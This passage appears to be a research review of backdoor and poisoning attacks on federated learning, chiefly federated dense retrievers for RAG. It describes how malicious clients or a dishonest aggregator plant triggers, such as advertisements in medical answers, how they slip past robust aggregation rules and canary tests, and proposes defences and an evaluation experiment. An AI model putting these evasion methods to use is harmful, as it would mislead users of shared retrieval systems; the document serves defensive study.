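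When several clients have poisoned data, none of them has to scale up its update, because the poisoned parts all point in the same direction. If all ten updates contain a backdoor component of 0.1, so does their average, but if only one does, the average contains 0.01. In the experiments, the attack's success rate also depended on the number of poisoned clients. With the poison ratio held at 10%, it was below 1% when one client in ten had poisoned data and above 60% when four did.

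Two of the three defences that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed once affected clients became the majority. These results are less bleak than the paper's conclusion that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

A federation of retrievers could reach that point if all its members got their training data from one source. In FedE4RAG, the same language model wrote the training questions for all five companies. Someone who could tamper with that step would affect every client without joining the federation or sending an update. It is unknown how much poisoned data this would take, since Zhao and colleagues measured generated answers and not rankings.

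The server's operator can alter the shared model most directly. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied an operator who runs the training as agreed, then alters the final model just before releasing it, so that no later honest updates can weaken the backdoor. The operator's aim was to make a medical, mental-health or legal assistant insert an advertisement, such as a recommendation for a particular clinic, into its answers to triggered questions.

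The operator has no client data to train on, so its choice of substitute data matters. In a preliminary test with a medical assistant, the unaltered model's answers scored 7.69 out of 10.

| Data used to plant the backdoor | Triggered answers that contained the advertisement | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
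| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

To approximate the clients' data, Zhu and colleagues recovered some of its words from the clients' updates and used a language model to turn them into plausible questions and answers. With this substitute data, the advertisement appeared in 90% to 100% of triggered answers in most tests, and ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. The operator had to analyse only 5% to 20% of the updates.

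The same method could in principle supply questions and passages for tampering with a retriever, but the operator would need to see individual updates. FedE4RAG's encryption would prevent that unless the operator colluded with one of the clients, all of whom can decrypt the combined result. Encryption also doesn't prove that the server has added up the updates honestly, and an operator who can add encrypted numbers could presumably include some of its own. Mao and colleagues assume in their threat model that the operator neither colludes with clients nor tampers with the sum.

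## Can the server keep a malicious update out?

A server that can read each client's update doesn't have to weight all updates equally. Some robust aggregation rules stop simple backdoors in image classifiers, but they have to tell malicious updates from honest ones, which is hardest when clients hold different kinds of documents.

### Rules for combining updates

Sun and colleagues tested the simplest rule, a cap on update length. It rejects no client, so it can be used even when honest clients differ from one another.

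For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the changes that clients propose for each weight and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both rules resist extreme values as long as fewer than half of the updates are malicious, but the trimmed mean must also drop at least as many values from each end as there are malicious updates.

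Krum compares whole updates. If n clients take part and up to f of them may be malicious, update g_i gets the score

s(i) = Σ ‖g_i − g_j‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the others. It has to choose f in advance, and n must be greater than 2f + 2, so a federation of five companies like FedE4RAG's could allow for one dishonest member.

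The table applies these rules to the earlier example of one weight and six clients, where the attacker sends 0.50. The five honest clients send 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 if their data are similar, and −0.40, −0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60 if their data differ.

| Result for the weight | Similar clients | Different clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest clients only | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of all six | 0.17 | 0.21 |
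| Median | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest value | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

All three robust rules end up close to the honest average when the clients are similar, but they do worse than the plain average when the clients differ from one another. In that case, the trimmed mean throws out two honest values and keeps the malicious one.

FLTrust compares each client's update with a reference update instead of with other clients' updates. The server produces the reference by training the current model on a small, clean dataset of its own. It rescales every client's update to the reference's length and weights it in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two, or by zero if the angle is 90 degrees or more. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority of clients, but it needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. *BackFed* objects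 that such a dataset contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. The objection is weaker for retrievers because public pairs of questions and passages exist, although these may cover specialist subjects poorly.

In FLAME, the server groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, and shortens the remaining ones to the median length. It then adds random noise to the combined model to weaken any remaining backdoor. This defense requires most clients to be honest and their updates to point in roughly similar directions.

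In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as rules for clients with similar data. They list capping, FLTrust and FLAME as suitable even when clients' data differ.

A rule that depends on an honest majority needs one in every round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, at least five of the ten will be malicious in about one round in seven.

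### Two benchmarks that disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). All clients took part in every round. The table gives the average success rate of seven attacks, six of them backdoors, when clients trained for several passes per round. An attack succeeded on an image if the classifier put it in the category the attacker wanted.

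| Rule | Digits, similar clients | Digits, different clients | Photographs, similar clients | Photographs, different clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 91% | 76% | 42% | 56% |
| Capping | 91% | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Median | 59% | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 61% | 54% | 62% |
| Krum | 20% | 46% | 8% | 11% |
| FLTrust | 21% | 14% | 46% | 45% |
| FLAME | 6% | 40% | 21% | 20% |

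Capping, the median and the trimmed mean gave no protection on the photographs. Krum and FLAME did much better there, but on the digits they lost much of their advantage when clients' data differed. Krum also reduced ordinary accuracy. On the photographs, it reached 75% when clients had similar data and 55% when their data differed, compared with 70% for the plain average in the latter case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with different data.

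*BackFed* reports worse results for FLAME. In its tests on the same photographs, ten of 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time under FLAME and 58% under plain averaging. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4% of the updates it removed were malicious. Because it removed mostly honest updates, it probably increased the attackers' share of the average. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including how many clients take part in a round, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

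Krum held the same persistent backdoor to a 5% success rate. But when all the attackers acted in a single round and scaled up their updates, the backdoor succeeded 76% of the time, because the scaled updates were closer to one another than to the honest ones. The trimmed mean and capping kept that attack's success rate to 1% or less, though both had done badly against the persistent backdoor. An attacker who knows the server's rule can therefore choose the attack that the rule works worst against. One attack that optimises its trigger succeeded every time against every rule tested from this group: capping, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME.

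### Looking for agreement instead of outliers

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that clients who plant the same backdoor send unusually similar updates. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network and excludes those whose positions don't fit the majority's.

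The FedGraph tests used language models with about seven billion weights. Ten clients trained with LoRA, and all took part in every round. In the main detection test, four of them tried to make the model answer triggered prompts with insults. FedGraph caught 95.5% of the malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of the honest ones, while FLAME caught at most 31% and excluded at least 40% of the honest ones. FedGraph made each round about 20% longer with 50 clients.

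The abstract states that FedGraph consistently reduced attack success to below 10%, but the detailed results show exceptions. On one task, the attacker wanted the model to misjudge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the model misjudged 29% to 50% of triggered sentences. Most of these were probably ordinary mistakes, since the error rate without the trigger was about the same. On another task, however, the model wrongly refused 18% of triggered requests and none of the requests without the trigger.

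The quality of the models is also doubtful. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with plain averaging, FLAME and a third defence. A working model of this size would normally score far below 353 on ordinary text. Adding strong noise to the updates blocked every attack, but the resulting model produced gibberish. With the milder noise used in FLAME, attack success rates were 47% to 87%.

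FedGraph is weakest against a lone attacker, whose updates have no other attacker's updates to match. With one malicious client in ten, it caught only 30% to 40% of the malicious updates. Chen and colleagues argue that a lone attacker achieves little anyway, because the backdoor succeeded only about 10% of the time in that setting under plain averaging. But they trained for at most 20 rounds, and a longer run would give the attacker more chances.

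Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the number of malicious updates that reach the server may matter more than the number of malicious members. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a different paper with the same short title, found that adding attackers raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. But in one test with scaled updates, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers.

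### Why retrievers are harder to protect

These experiments all used classifiers or language models. In a federated retriever, clients' documents differ by subject, so an honest specialist can look like an outlier. Of the five companies in FedE4RAG, only Activision Blizzard makes video games. Suppose training on its questions about games changes some weight by 0.5, while the other four companies' training leaves that weight unchanged. Averaging the five updates would change the weight by 0.1, but taking the median would discard Activision Blizzard's change and leave the weight as it was.

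The median would also block a lone attacker who altered the same weight, for example in the table row of a rare word. The server can't tell the two cases apart from the numbers, because in both cases only one client submits the change.

A rule that checks for agreement has the opposite problem. Two of the five companies, Procter & Gamble and PepsiCo, sell consumer goods, so their honest updates may resemble each other more than they resemble the other companies' updates. FedGraph's tests provide little evidence about this risk, because Chen and colleagues varied the length of the texts each client held but not their subject.

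Some defences, including two in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, also depend on the structure of a classifier. FoolsGold compares clients by the weights of the last layer, which directly determine the score of each category. DeepSight partly relies on differences in the predicted scores. A dense retriever outputs an embedding and has no categories, so neither method can be applied to it without changes.

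The server could instead test whether retrieval still works after each round, but a narrow redirection hardly changes the average score. If a trigger word occurred in 0.8% of questions and all of those failed, FedE4RAG's score of 79 out of 100 would be expected to fall only to 78.4. A random sample of 100 questions would also have a 45% chance of not containing the trigger.

### Privacy against inspection

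Every check described so far, except testing the finished model, requires the server to read individual updates. *BackFed* explicitly assumes a trustworthy server that sees every update unencoded. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent the server from reading individual updates, as is the homomorphic encryption in FedE4RAG. Mao and colleagues adopted that encryption because attackers may be able to reconstruct private data from updates, so turning it off would bring back that risk.

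Encryption makes robust rules such as the median harder to run, but not impossible. The scheme in FedE4RAG lets the server add and multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough to compute an average. A median also requires checking which numbers are larger, and the scheme can do that only through long approximate calculations.

One compromise is to divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group totals. With 100 clients in ten groups, each client's update is hidden among ten. But a single attacker can spoil a whole group, so five attackers in different groups can remove the honest majority that the median needs. The closest evidence is from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tested bucketing, a method that averages random groups of updates before applying Krum. On the digits, switching from the plain average to bucketing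 raised the attacks' success rate from 77% to 81% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90% to 48%. Bucketing was meant to handle differences between clients, not to protect privacy, but these results still count against grouping.

Cryptography offers other ways around the conflict. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) belongs to a line of work that seeks both protections at once ("Byzantine" means that participants may behave arbitrarily badly). In one general approach, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to two servers, which jointly calculate distances or medians without seeing the original update. This takes more computing and communication, and the two servers can break the privacy if they collude. Alternatively, a client can prove cryptographically that its update is under the cap without revealing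 anything else. This would stop an attacker from replacing the model with one huge update, but it would not address the persistent attacks that capping handled badly in both benchmarks.

A third option is to run the aggregation in a sealed part of a processor that even the server's operator can't read. Mao and colleagues describe C-FedRAG, a system that uses such hardware to protect retrieval and answering. The clients would then have to trust the hardware and the program running on it.

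The server could also inspect other data that clients send with their updates. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) does this for the image-text model CLIP. Clients train only a few vectors added to the text input, and the image encoder stays fixed. Each client also sends embeddings of its training images, and a detector flags those that look poisoned. The server excludes the clients with the most flagged embeddings, so it needs an upper limit on the number of attackers.

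With a quarter of the clients malicious, the detector reduced a backdoor's success on aircraft photographs from 94% to 8%, while FLAME reduced it to 16% and the median only to 79%. Of these defences, the detector is the closest to one designed for a retriever, but it would be hard to transfer. Khan and colleagues argue that embeddings from a fixed encoder are less likely to leak private information, whereas Mao and colleagues list the extraction of sensitive information from embeddings as a threat to RAG. The detector also learned to recognise artificial noise in images, but if the trigger is a topic, the poisoned questions and their embeddings are ordinary, and only the pairing with the wrong document is suspicious. A dishonest client could presumably also send embeddings of clean data that it never trained on.

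### Testing the combined model in each round

Testing the combined model avoids much of this conflict, because secure aggregation reveals the combined update anyway. Before releasing a new version, the server could run a fixed set of canary queries, whose correct results it knows in advance, over a public reference collection. If the results got worse, it would keep the previous version.

The reference collection needs new embeddings in each round, but producing them would take little computation for a model of that size. FedE4RAG's smaller test collection has 6,656 pages, so 25 rounds would mean embedding about 166,000 pages.

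The server should score each subject separately. Suppose 20 of 1,000 canary queries concern dementia and a backdoor makes 10 of them fail. The overall score falls by only one percentage point, but the dementia score falls by 50.

The server should also compare each version with the original model as well as the previous one. In the earlier worked example, a triggered query had to move 32.5 degrees before the wrong document ranked first. Spread over 25 rounds, that is 1.3 degrees per round, which could look like normal training if the server compared only neighbouring versions. Honest training also moves embeddings over 25 rounds, so a large total shift would justify a closer look without proving an attack.

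A failed test doesn't show which client sent the malicious update. A server that can read individual updates could repeat the test leaving out one client at a time, which takes five extra runs in a federation of five. Under secure aggregation, the server can't read individual updates and can only reject the whole round, so one malicious client could stall training by making every round fail.

In FedE4RAG, even the combined update is encrypted when it reaches the server, so the clients would have to decrypt it and test it themselves. One advantage is that each client could test the new version with private questions about its own subject, then vote on whether to accept it. But a dishonest client could vote falsely, and if one objection were enough to block a version, that client could again stall the training.

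A canary query reveals a backdoor only if the query activates it. A backdoor triggered by a topic should show up if the queries cover that topic, but one triggered by a specific word can go undetected in every round unless a query contains that word.

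## Has a federated retriever been steered in this way?

In their June 2026 survey, Palanisamy and colleagues write that a manipulated retriever can redirect classes of queries over a clean index, and that this "may occur" through malicious updates in federated training. They cite one paper for each half of the claim, but neither paper involves changing a retriever's weights.

Xu and colleagues used tampered checkpoints to show that a retriever can redirect queries over a clean index. It is a reasonable guess that malicious federated updates could do the same, but the experiments that come closest to testing this all differ from that attack in some important way.

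### What the cited papers tested

For the clean index, the survey cites *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who wanted to poison a corpus with fewer planted texts. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question so that false texts outnumber true ones. In a check of 50 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary search usually returned fewer than three relevant texts among its top five. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, without access to the retriever's parameters.

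In this attack the index is poisoned and the retriever is clean, which is the opposite of what the claim describes. The attack depends on a clean retriever, because the planted text reaches the top results only if the retriever correctly ranks it as relevant to the question.

For federated updates, the survey cites *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Its threat model also rules out tampering with the model: "the retriever and LLMs remain intact and unmodified". The confusion is understandable because BadRAG does redirect a class of queries. The attacker chooses a topic, such as a political party, collects words that signal it, and adjusts the wording of a passage until its embedding is close to questions containing those words and far from other questions. Ten such passages, 0.04% of the corpus, gave a 98.2% success rate at getting planted passages retrieved.

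BadRAG uses a contrastive loss much like the one that trains a backdoored retriever, and Xue and colleagues call the result a retrieval backdoor. But they use the loss to change the words of a passage, not the retriever's weights. The attack adds a document close to the triggered queries in embedding space instead of moving the queries toward a document, as a tampered retriever does.

The survey repeats the warning in its discussion of federated RAG, this time citing a 2020 paper by Fung and colleagues about fake clients in federated learning generally. It cites a real backdoored retriever, by Clop and Teglia, but only in a passage on prompt injection. It also lists preventing the poisoning of shared retrievers as an open problem, which describes the evidence better than the original claim does.

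Other reviewers have not pointed to a direct demonstration either. In the doctoral thesis *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, Wang (2024) calls federated training of rankers based on pretrained language models, which include dense retrievers, "still unexplored". Mao and colleagues have since trained a dense retriever in a federation, but with no attackers. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, compare backdoors across several kinds of encoder, and the only federated attack in their comparison is on images. In the known literature, then, no federated retriever has been steered in this way, though these reviewers may have missed a demonstration on a text retriever or one may have appeared since.

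### Making a federated ranker worse

The nearest experiment on search is in Wang and Zuccon (2023), *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*. They studied online learning to rank, in which a ranking model learns from users' clicks. Ten clients, one to four of them malicious, shared one ranker. In each of 10,000 rounds, every client ran five searches, adjusted its copy of the ranker according to the clicks, and sent the result to the server.

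The datasets contained no clicks, so Wang and Zuccon simulated three kinds of user: a careful one who never clicks on an irrelevant document, one who tends to stop after finding something reasonable, and one who clicks on many results with little regard for relevance. In the simplest attack, the malicious clients clicked mainly on the worst documents. When honest users clicked carelessly, two malicious clients out of ten were enough to damage the ranking significantly. More were needed when honest users were careful, because the honest updates resembled one another and the malicious ones stood out more.

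A more elaborate attack, which computes a harmful update tailored to the server's aggregation rule, did more damage than false clicks. In its strongest form, the attackers also know every honest client's update. This helped when one or two clients were malicious, but with three or four, the attackers did about as well using only their own data.

Wang and Zuccon tested four robust rules: Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, and Multi-Krum, which averages several updates with good Krum scores instead of adopting one. Krum and Multi-Krum generally worked best against false clicks, except on the smallest dataset. The tailored attack was more successful against those two than against the median or the trimmed mean. With only one malicious client, Krum usually did not help, because it reduced ranking quality more than the attack did. The tests with four malicious clients used ten clients in total,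 just short of Krum's requirement of more than 2 × 4 + 2.

Some of the aggregation rules lowered ranking quality even when nobody attacked. According to the results section, these were Krum and the median, but according to the summary of findings, they were Krum and the trimmed mean. Krum's effect is easy to explain, because it keeps only one of the ten clients' updates each round and so uses only five of the 50 searches they run. Similarly, a trimmed mean set up for four attackers discards eight of the ten values for each weight.

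An operator who doesn't know whether an attack is under way has to accept this drawback all the time. Wang and Zuccon suggest that a reliable detector would let the operator turn on the defence only when needed. That might work for an attack that makes all results worse, but it would work less well for a backdoor, which leaves most results unchanged.

The biggest difference from the survey's claim is that these attackers wanted to worsen rankings for everybody, with no trigger or target document. Their ranker was also very different from a dense retriever. It reordered candidates that had already been selected, and it used 46 to 700 numerical features for each pair of query and document instead of the text.

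Most of the published results are for a linear ranker, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Such a model may be unable to hold a backdoor. No choice of weights would make it favour one document only when the query contains a certain word, unless some feature recorded that word. Changing the weights can still worsen results for many queries, for example by lowering the weight on the number of matching words. A small neural network gave similar results in the untargeted tests, but nobody tried to give it a trigger.

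The experiment does show that a minority of clients can damage a shared ranking model through the updates they send. In related work, Wang found that standard federated methods for handling differences between clients' data did not carry over to learning to rank, so attacks and defences developed on image classifiers may not carry over to retrievers either.

### Backdooring a federated image encoder

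An experiment on images comes closer to the mechanism. In *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), clients trained a shared image encoder on unlabelled images with a contrastive loss. A malicious client aimed to make classifiers later built on the encoder put any image with a trigger into a chosen category.

The malicious client's objective has three terms:

- The attack term pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of a reference image from the chosen category.
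- The reference term keeps the reference image close to where the current shared encoder puts it.
- The clean term does the same for ordinary images.

This is almost the method for backdooring a retriever, with the triggered image in place of the query and the reference image in place of the target document. In the finished encoder, most cosine similarities between triggered images and the reference were close to 1. A text query that close to its target document would normally retrieve it at or near the top of the results.

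In the main tests, three of the ten clients in each round were malicious. The ranges below cover two versions of the attack, one in which the attackers shared their targets and one in which each had its own. The last column shows how often the classifier chose the attacker's category with an unattacked encoder.

| Images to classify | Attack success, similar clients | Attack success, different clients | Without an attack |
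|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78–90% | 75–83% | 31–36% |
| Small photographs | 93–96% | 89–91% | 11–12% |
| Traffic signs | 96% | 95% | 18–19% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to five points for house numbers and by less than two points for the other datasets. The backdoor was slightly weaker when clients held different kinds of data. Yoo and Kwak found the opposite with newsgroup posts, so differences between clients' data do not reliably help the attacker.

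The attackers' own data mattered too. In one test, the honest clients trained on the small photographs while the attackers used a separate collection of animal pictures. The attack's success rate on the photographs was only 47% to 63%. It was 92% to 96% when the attackers used a much larger and more varied collection. Someone attacking a medical retriever might also need text that resembles the other members' documents, although public medical text is not hard to find.

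Huang and colleagues tried two defences. Capping the updates and adding noise stopped an attacker who sent one greatly enlarged update, but not attackers who took part in every round. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates look alike, held back attackers with a shared target. The backdoors got past it when each attacker had a different target, because their updates looked less alike. By the same logic, attackers who each redirected a different query class might be harder to catch than attackers who all redirected the same one.

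Kuniyilh and Machacy wrongly list this study as having considered no defence. They also write that the attack works when the attacker controls only a small fraction of clients, but the attacker in this study controlled three in ten in every round.

This experiment used images rather than text, but a bigger difference from a text retriever is how success is measured. A classifier divides the embedding space into a few regions, and a triggered image only has to land somewhere in the right region, which may be large when there are only ten categories. A triggered query has to land closer to its target document than to any of perhaps millions of others. Suppressing evidence takes less precision, so the results give more support to the idea that a federated client could hide evidence than that it could promote a chosen page.

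Two related studies address the claim about as indirectly. *EmInspector* (2024) also deals with backdoors in federated image encoders. Its malicious clients either use the same trigger or each train on a different piece of it, and the proposed defence inspects embeddings. In the attack Khan and colleagues studied, the attacker optimises the trigger to shift an image's embedding and leaves the encoders' weights unchanged.

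### How the pieces fit together

Yoo and Kwak's experiments come closest in the kind of data they use. Their paper opens with a picture of an attacker who makes a system recommend content that the attacker has uploaded. But they tested models that classify or generate text, and did not measure rankings. The table compares the closest experiments with the survey's claim, which would need a "yes" in every column.

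| Experiment | Federated training | Reads text | Responds to a trigger | Ranks documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, tampered checkpoint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoo and Kwak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | No, images | Yes | No |
| Wang and Zuccon | Yes | No, numerical features | No | Yes |

Every column has at least one "yes", and there is a decent argument that these separate results would combine. Averaging works the same way whatever the weights are used for. If a backdoored text encoder exists, and a client can get enough of the necessary weight change into the average, the shared encoder will have the backdoor too.

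Malicious updates may not move a query far enough to change which documents it returns. Private indexes like those in FedE4RAG also make it harder to choose a target. The inference that steering would work therefore seems fairly safe for an attacker who controls a large share of the clients and targets a public document, but weak for an attacker who controls one client among hundreds.

### Attracting queries without changing any weights

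Some federated search systems don't train a shared retriever. Each member searches its own documents, and a router uses the members' profiles to decide which of them should receive a question. In routing hijacking, an attack from 2026, a dishonest member forges its profile to attract questions that should have gone to other members.

Suppose three hospitals take part, and only one specialises in dementia. If another hospital falsely claims in its profile to have a large dementia collection, the router may send it every dementia question. To the user, this looks much like a redirected class of queries, and the honest hospitals' indexes are unchanged.

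In routing hijacking, the attacker answers from its own collection, which it can fill with anything, and no model's weights change. Robust aggregation could not stop this attack, because there is no update to reject. The operator would have to check whether members' profiles match their collections. Routing hijacking threatens federated search, but it is not evidence that a malicious update can steer a retriever.

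### Are there enough malicious clients?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that real federated deployments have too few malicious clients for poisoning to do much harm. They focused on attacks that reduce a model's overall performance. If they are right, experiments in which three of every ten clients are attackers are weak evidence of what would happen in practice.

The sceptics are more likely to be right about a federation of phones, because the server would rarely pick several attackers at once. If 0.1% of the members were malicious and the server picked ten at random for each round, three or more of the ten would be malicious about once in eight million rounds. Huang and colleagues had that many in every round of their main tests. Even if the server picked 100 clients, only about one round in ten would include any attacker. Wang, who tested no federation larger than ten in the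 poisoning experiments, accepts that a smaller share of attackers makes the attack harder. The variety of users' searches and clicks might also hinder it.

The best counterexample is Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack, which succeeded when 0.1% of clients were malicious, but only on the easier of their tasks. It does not show whether such a small share of clients could redirect a common class of queries.

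A stronger reply is that most proposed federated retrievers are for companies, hospitals and banks, not for millions of phones. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member is already 10% of the total, so a malicious share of 0.1% is impossible. In a federation of five, one member is 20%. In Wang and Zuccon's tests with careless users, false clicks did fairly little damage at 10% and began to do serious damage at 20%.

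Hospitals sign contracts and know whom to sue, so a federation of hospitals probably has no malicious members most of the time. But an intruder who broke into one hospital's training server could send updates in its name, and the other members would see only a familiar participant. An attacker could also poison examples in a dataset that all the members use, which would not require a malicious member.

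The sceptical case is therefore convincing for large, open federations, where an attacker would need thousands of devices or fake accounts. For small ones, the relevant question is how likely any member is to be compromised, not what share of members are attackers. Experiments on model training can't measure that likelihood.

### The experiment that would settle it

A researcher could test the claim without unusual resources by starting from FedE4RAG, adding attackers, and measuring their effect on the ranking.

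Experimenters should first train the same backdoor centrally, on the attacker's data alone. If it fails even then, its failure in the federation wouldn't show that federated training stopped it. If it works centrally but fails in the federation, either averaging or the honest clients' training must have stopped it.

The main test could use ten clients whose documents cover different subjects, with one or two of the clients malicious. To answer the sceptics, a second test would need about 1,000 clients, one of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. It would also have to run much longer than FedE4RAG's 25 rounds, in which the server would have only a 22% chance of picking the malicious client even once. In 1,000 rounds, that client would take part about ten times.

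Two query classes would cover the important cases. The first is queries containing a common word that people use without meaning to trigger the backdoor. The second is queries on a topic in which one honest client specialises, because a robust aggregation rule might mistake that client for the attacker. The test questions should differ from those in the attacker's training data, so that success shows control over a class rather than a memorised list.

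To keep the index strictly clean, the researcher would fix a public corpus before training, choose a genuine document in it as the target, and re-encode the same corpus with each trained model. A separate test should measure suppression on private collections that the attacker has never seen, since that is the situation in a federation of companies. The researcher should also run the same triggered questions on a retriever trained only by honest clients, to separate the backdoor's effect from the trigger word's own effect.

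The experiment should test five aggregation rules (plain averaging, a cap on update size, the median, Krum and FLTrust) against an attacker who knows which rule is in use. Each rule also needs a run with no attacker, since Wang and Zuccon found that a defence can hurt performance more than the attack does. Testing each rule on two query classes, with either one or two attackers, takes 20 runs. The five runs without an attacker bring the total to 25, or 125 if the researcher repeats each one five times to average out chance.

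The main measure would be how often the target appears in the top five for triggered questions, compared with the same questions without the trigger and with the honest retriever. For suppression, the main measure would be the share of relevant documents that drop out. Ordinary retrieval quality should be reported for each client's subject, because a rule that protects the average user may do so by ignoring a specialist. The researcher should also continue training after the attacker leaves, to see how long the backdoor lasts, and score a language model's answers separately from the ranking.

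A thousand triggered test questions would be enough for a useful negative result. If the target never appeared in the top five results, the true success rate for that model and query class would very probably be below 0.3%.

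## Which tests could reveal a tampered retriever before use?

Palanisamy and colleagues list "retriever integrity testing" among the defences against attacks on retrieval, but they don't name a test or describe how to run one. Several existing checks could be used. Some establish where a file came from, while others examine the model's rankings, embeddings or weights. None would catch every kind of backdoor, mainly because the tester doesn't know which queries activate it.

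### What a signature proves

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a developer who knows the hash of the genuine file can tell whether a download matches it. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

These checks would detect that an intruder had swapped the model before deployment, one of the routes that Liu and colleagues describe. They would not detect a backdoor that the publisher added deliberately or introduced unknowingly by training on poisoned data, because the publisher's signature would still be valid. Safe file formats would also miss such backdoors, since they block only hidden code.

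A signature also covers only one file. Every retrained or compressed variant of bge-m3 has its own hash, so a signature from the original developers would not verify the hundreds of versions that other people have uploaded. In a federation, a signed update shows which member sent it, but not whether that member was honest.

Hashes are still useful alongside behavioural tests. The attacker that Dai and colleagues consider may keep uploading new versions of a model to change which queries it targets. A developer who tests one version but automatically installs the latest could therefore run an untested model. The developer can prevent this by recording the hash of the tested file and rejecting any file with a different hash.

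The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025, but there seems to be no public count of how many retrievers are signed or how many users check the signatures. Dai and colleagues describe widespread reliance on unverified third-party models, which suggests that checking signatures is not yet routine.

### Why benchmark scores miss narrow backdoors

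A benchmark score is an average over many queries, so a backdoor that affects only a few of them barely changes it. If a share p of the queries contains the trigger and each loses L points, the average falls by p × L. Xu and colleagues found one trigger word in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, where the loss was at most 15.8 points of F1, so the average would fall by at most about 0.13 points. On questions without the trigger, the backdoored retrievers' scores differed from the original's by up to 1.92 points in either direction, about 15 times as much.

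A larger benchmark would reduce the effect of chance, so the tester could measure the difference in scores precisely. The tester still would not know what caused the difference, because honest retraining also changes the true score, often by more than 0.13 points.

Dai and colleagues compared their edited retriever with the original on 13 datasets. The largest change in any measure of ranking quality was a 2.8-point gain in mean reciprocal rank on one dataset. The backdoored code retrievers that Li, Lin and colleagues tested in 2025 also outscored the clean one on ordinary queries. A developer who chose a model by its benchmark score could therefore pick the tampered one.

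An attacker can also run a public benchmark before releasing the model. Dai and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a tampered language model whose accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by less than 0.1%.

A good benchmark score can rule out clumsy tampering, but not careful attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained a retriever directly to return the planted instruction, without the protections in their method, a standard measure of ranking quality on HotpotQA fell from 52.9% to 31.3%.

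### How many canary queries are enough?

If a backdoor's query class makes up a share p of all queries, the chance that n randomly chosen canary queries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a class covers 0.1% of queries, the probability that 1,000 canary queries all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires roughly 3/p canaries, where p is the class's share of queries, so this class would need about 3,000.

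| Share of queries in the class | Chance that 1,000 canaries all miss it | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (the trigger word's frequency in MuSiQue) | Almost zero | 99 |
| 0.8% (its frequency in TriviaQA) | 0.03% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if the canaries resemble real queries and the backdoor works on every triggered query. If it works on only half of them, the tester needs about twice as many canaries.

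Even if a canary hits the class, testers may not notice the backdoor, because retrievers also fail without one. FedE4RAG's retriever missed the right page for 21 of 100 test questions with no attacker involved. At that rate, 3,000 canaries would produce about 630 ordinary failures, and a few more caused by a backdoor would not stand out.

A document that keeps appearing for unrelated questions is easier to spot. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the Pavia Cathedral passage came up for about 2% of questions even without the trigger. At that rate, it might appear about 20 times in 1,000 canaries, mostly for questions unrelated to Italian churches. Counting how often each passage appears could reveal this backdoor even if no canary contained the trigger.

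Xu and colleagues did not try such a count. Their agent could also search several times per question, so a single search might return the passage less often. Untampered retrievers also return some passages unusually often. The test works only if the target is in the test collection, and it would probably not reveal an attack that suppresses evidence by promoting many different passages.

Testers can also design canaries to cover particular kinds of trigger instead of drawing them at random.

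| What activates the backdoor | How to cover it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One word | Add each of 30,000 words to the same ten questions, making 300,000 queries | Any added word changes the results a little |
| A three-word phrase | Try every combination of the same words | There are 27 trillion combinations |
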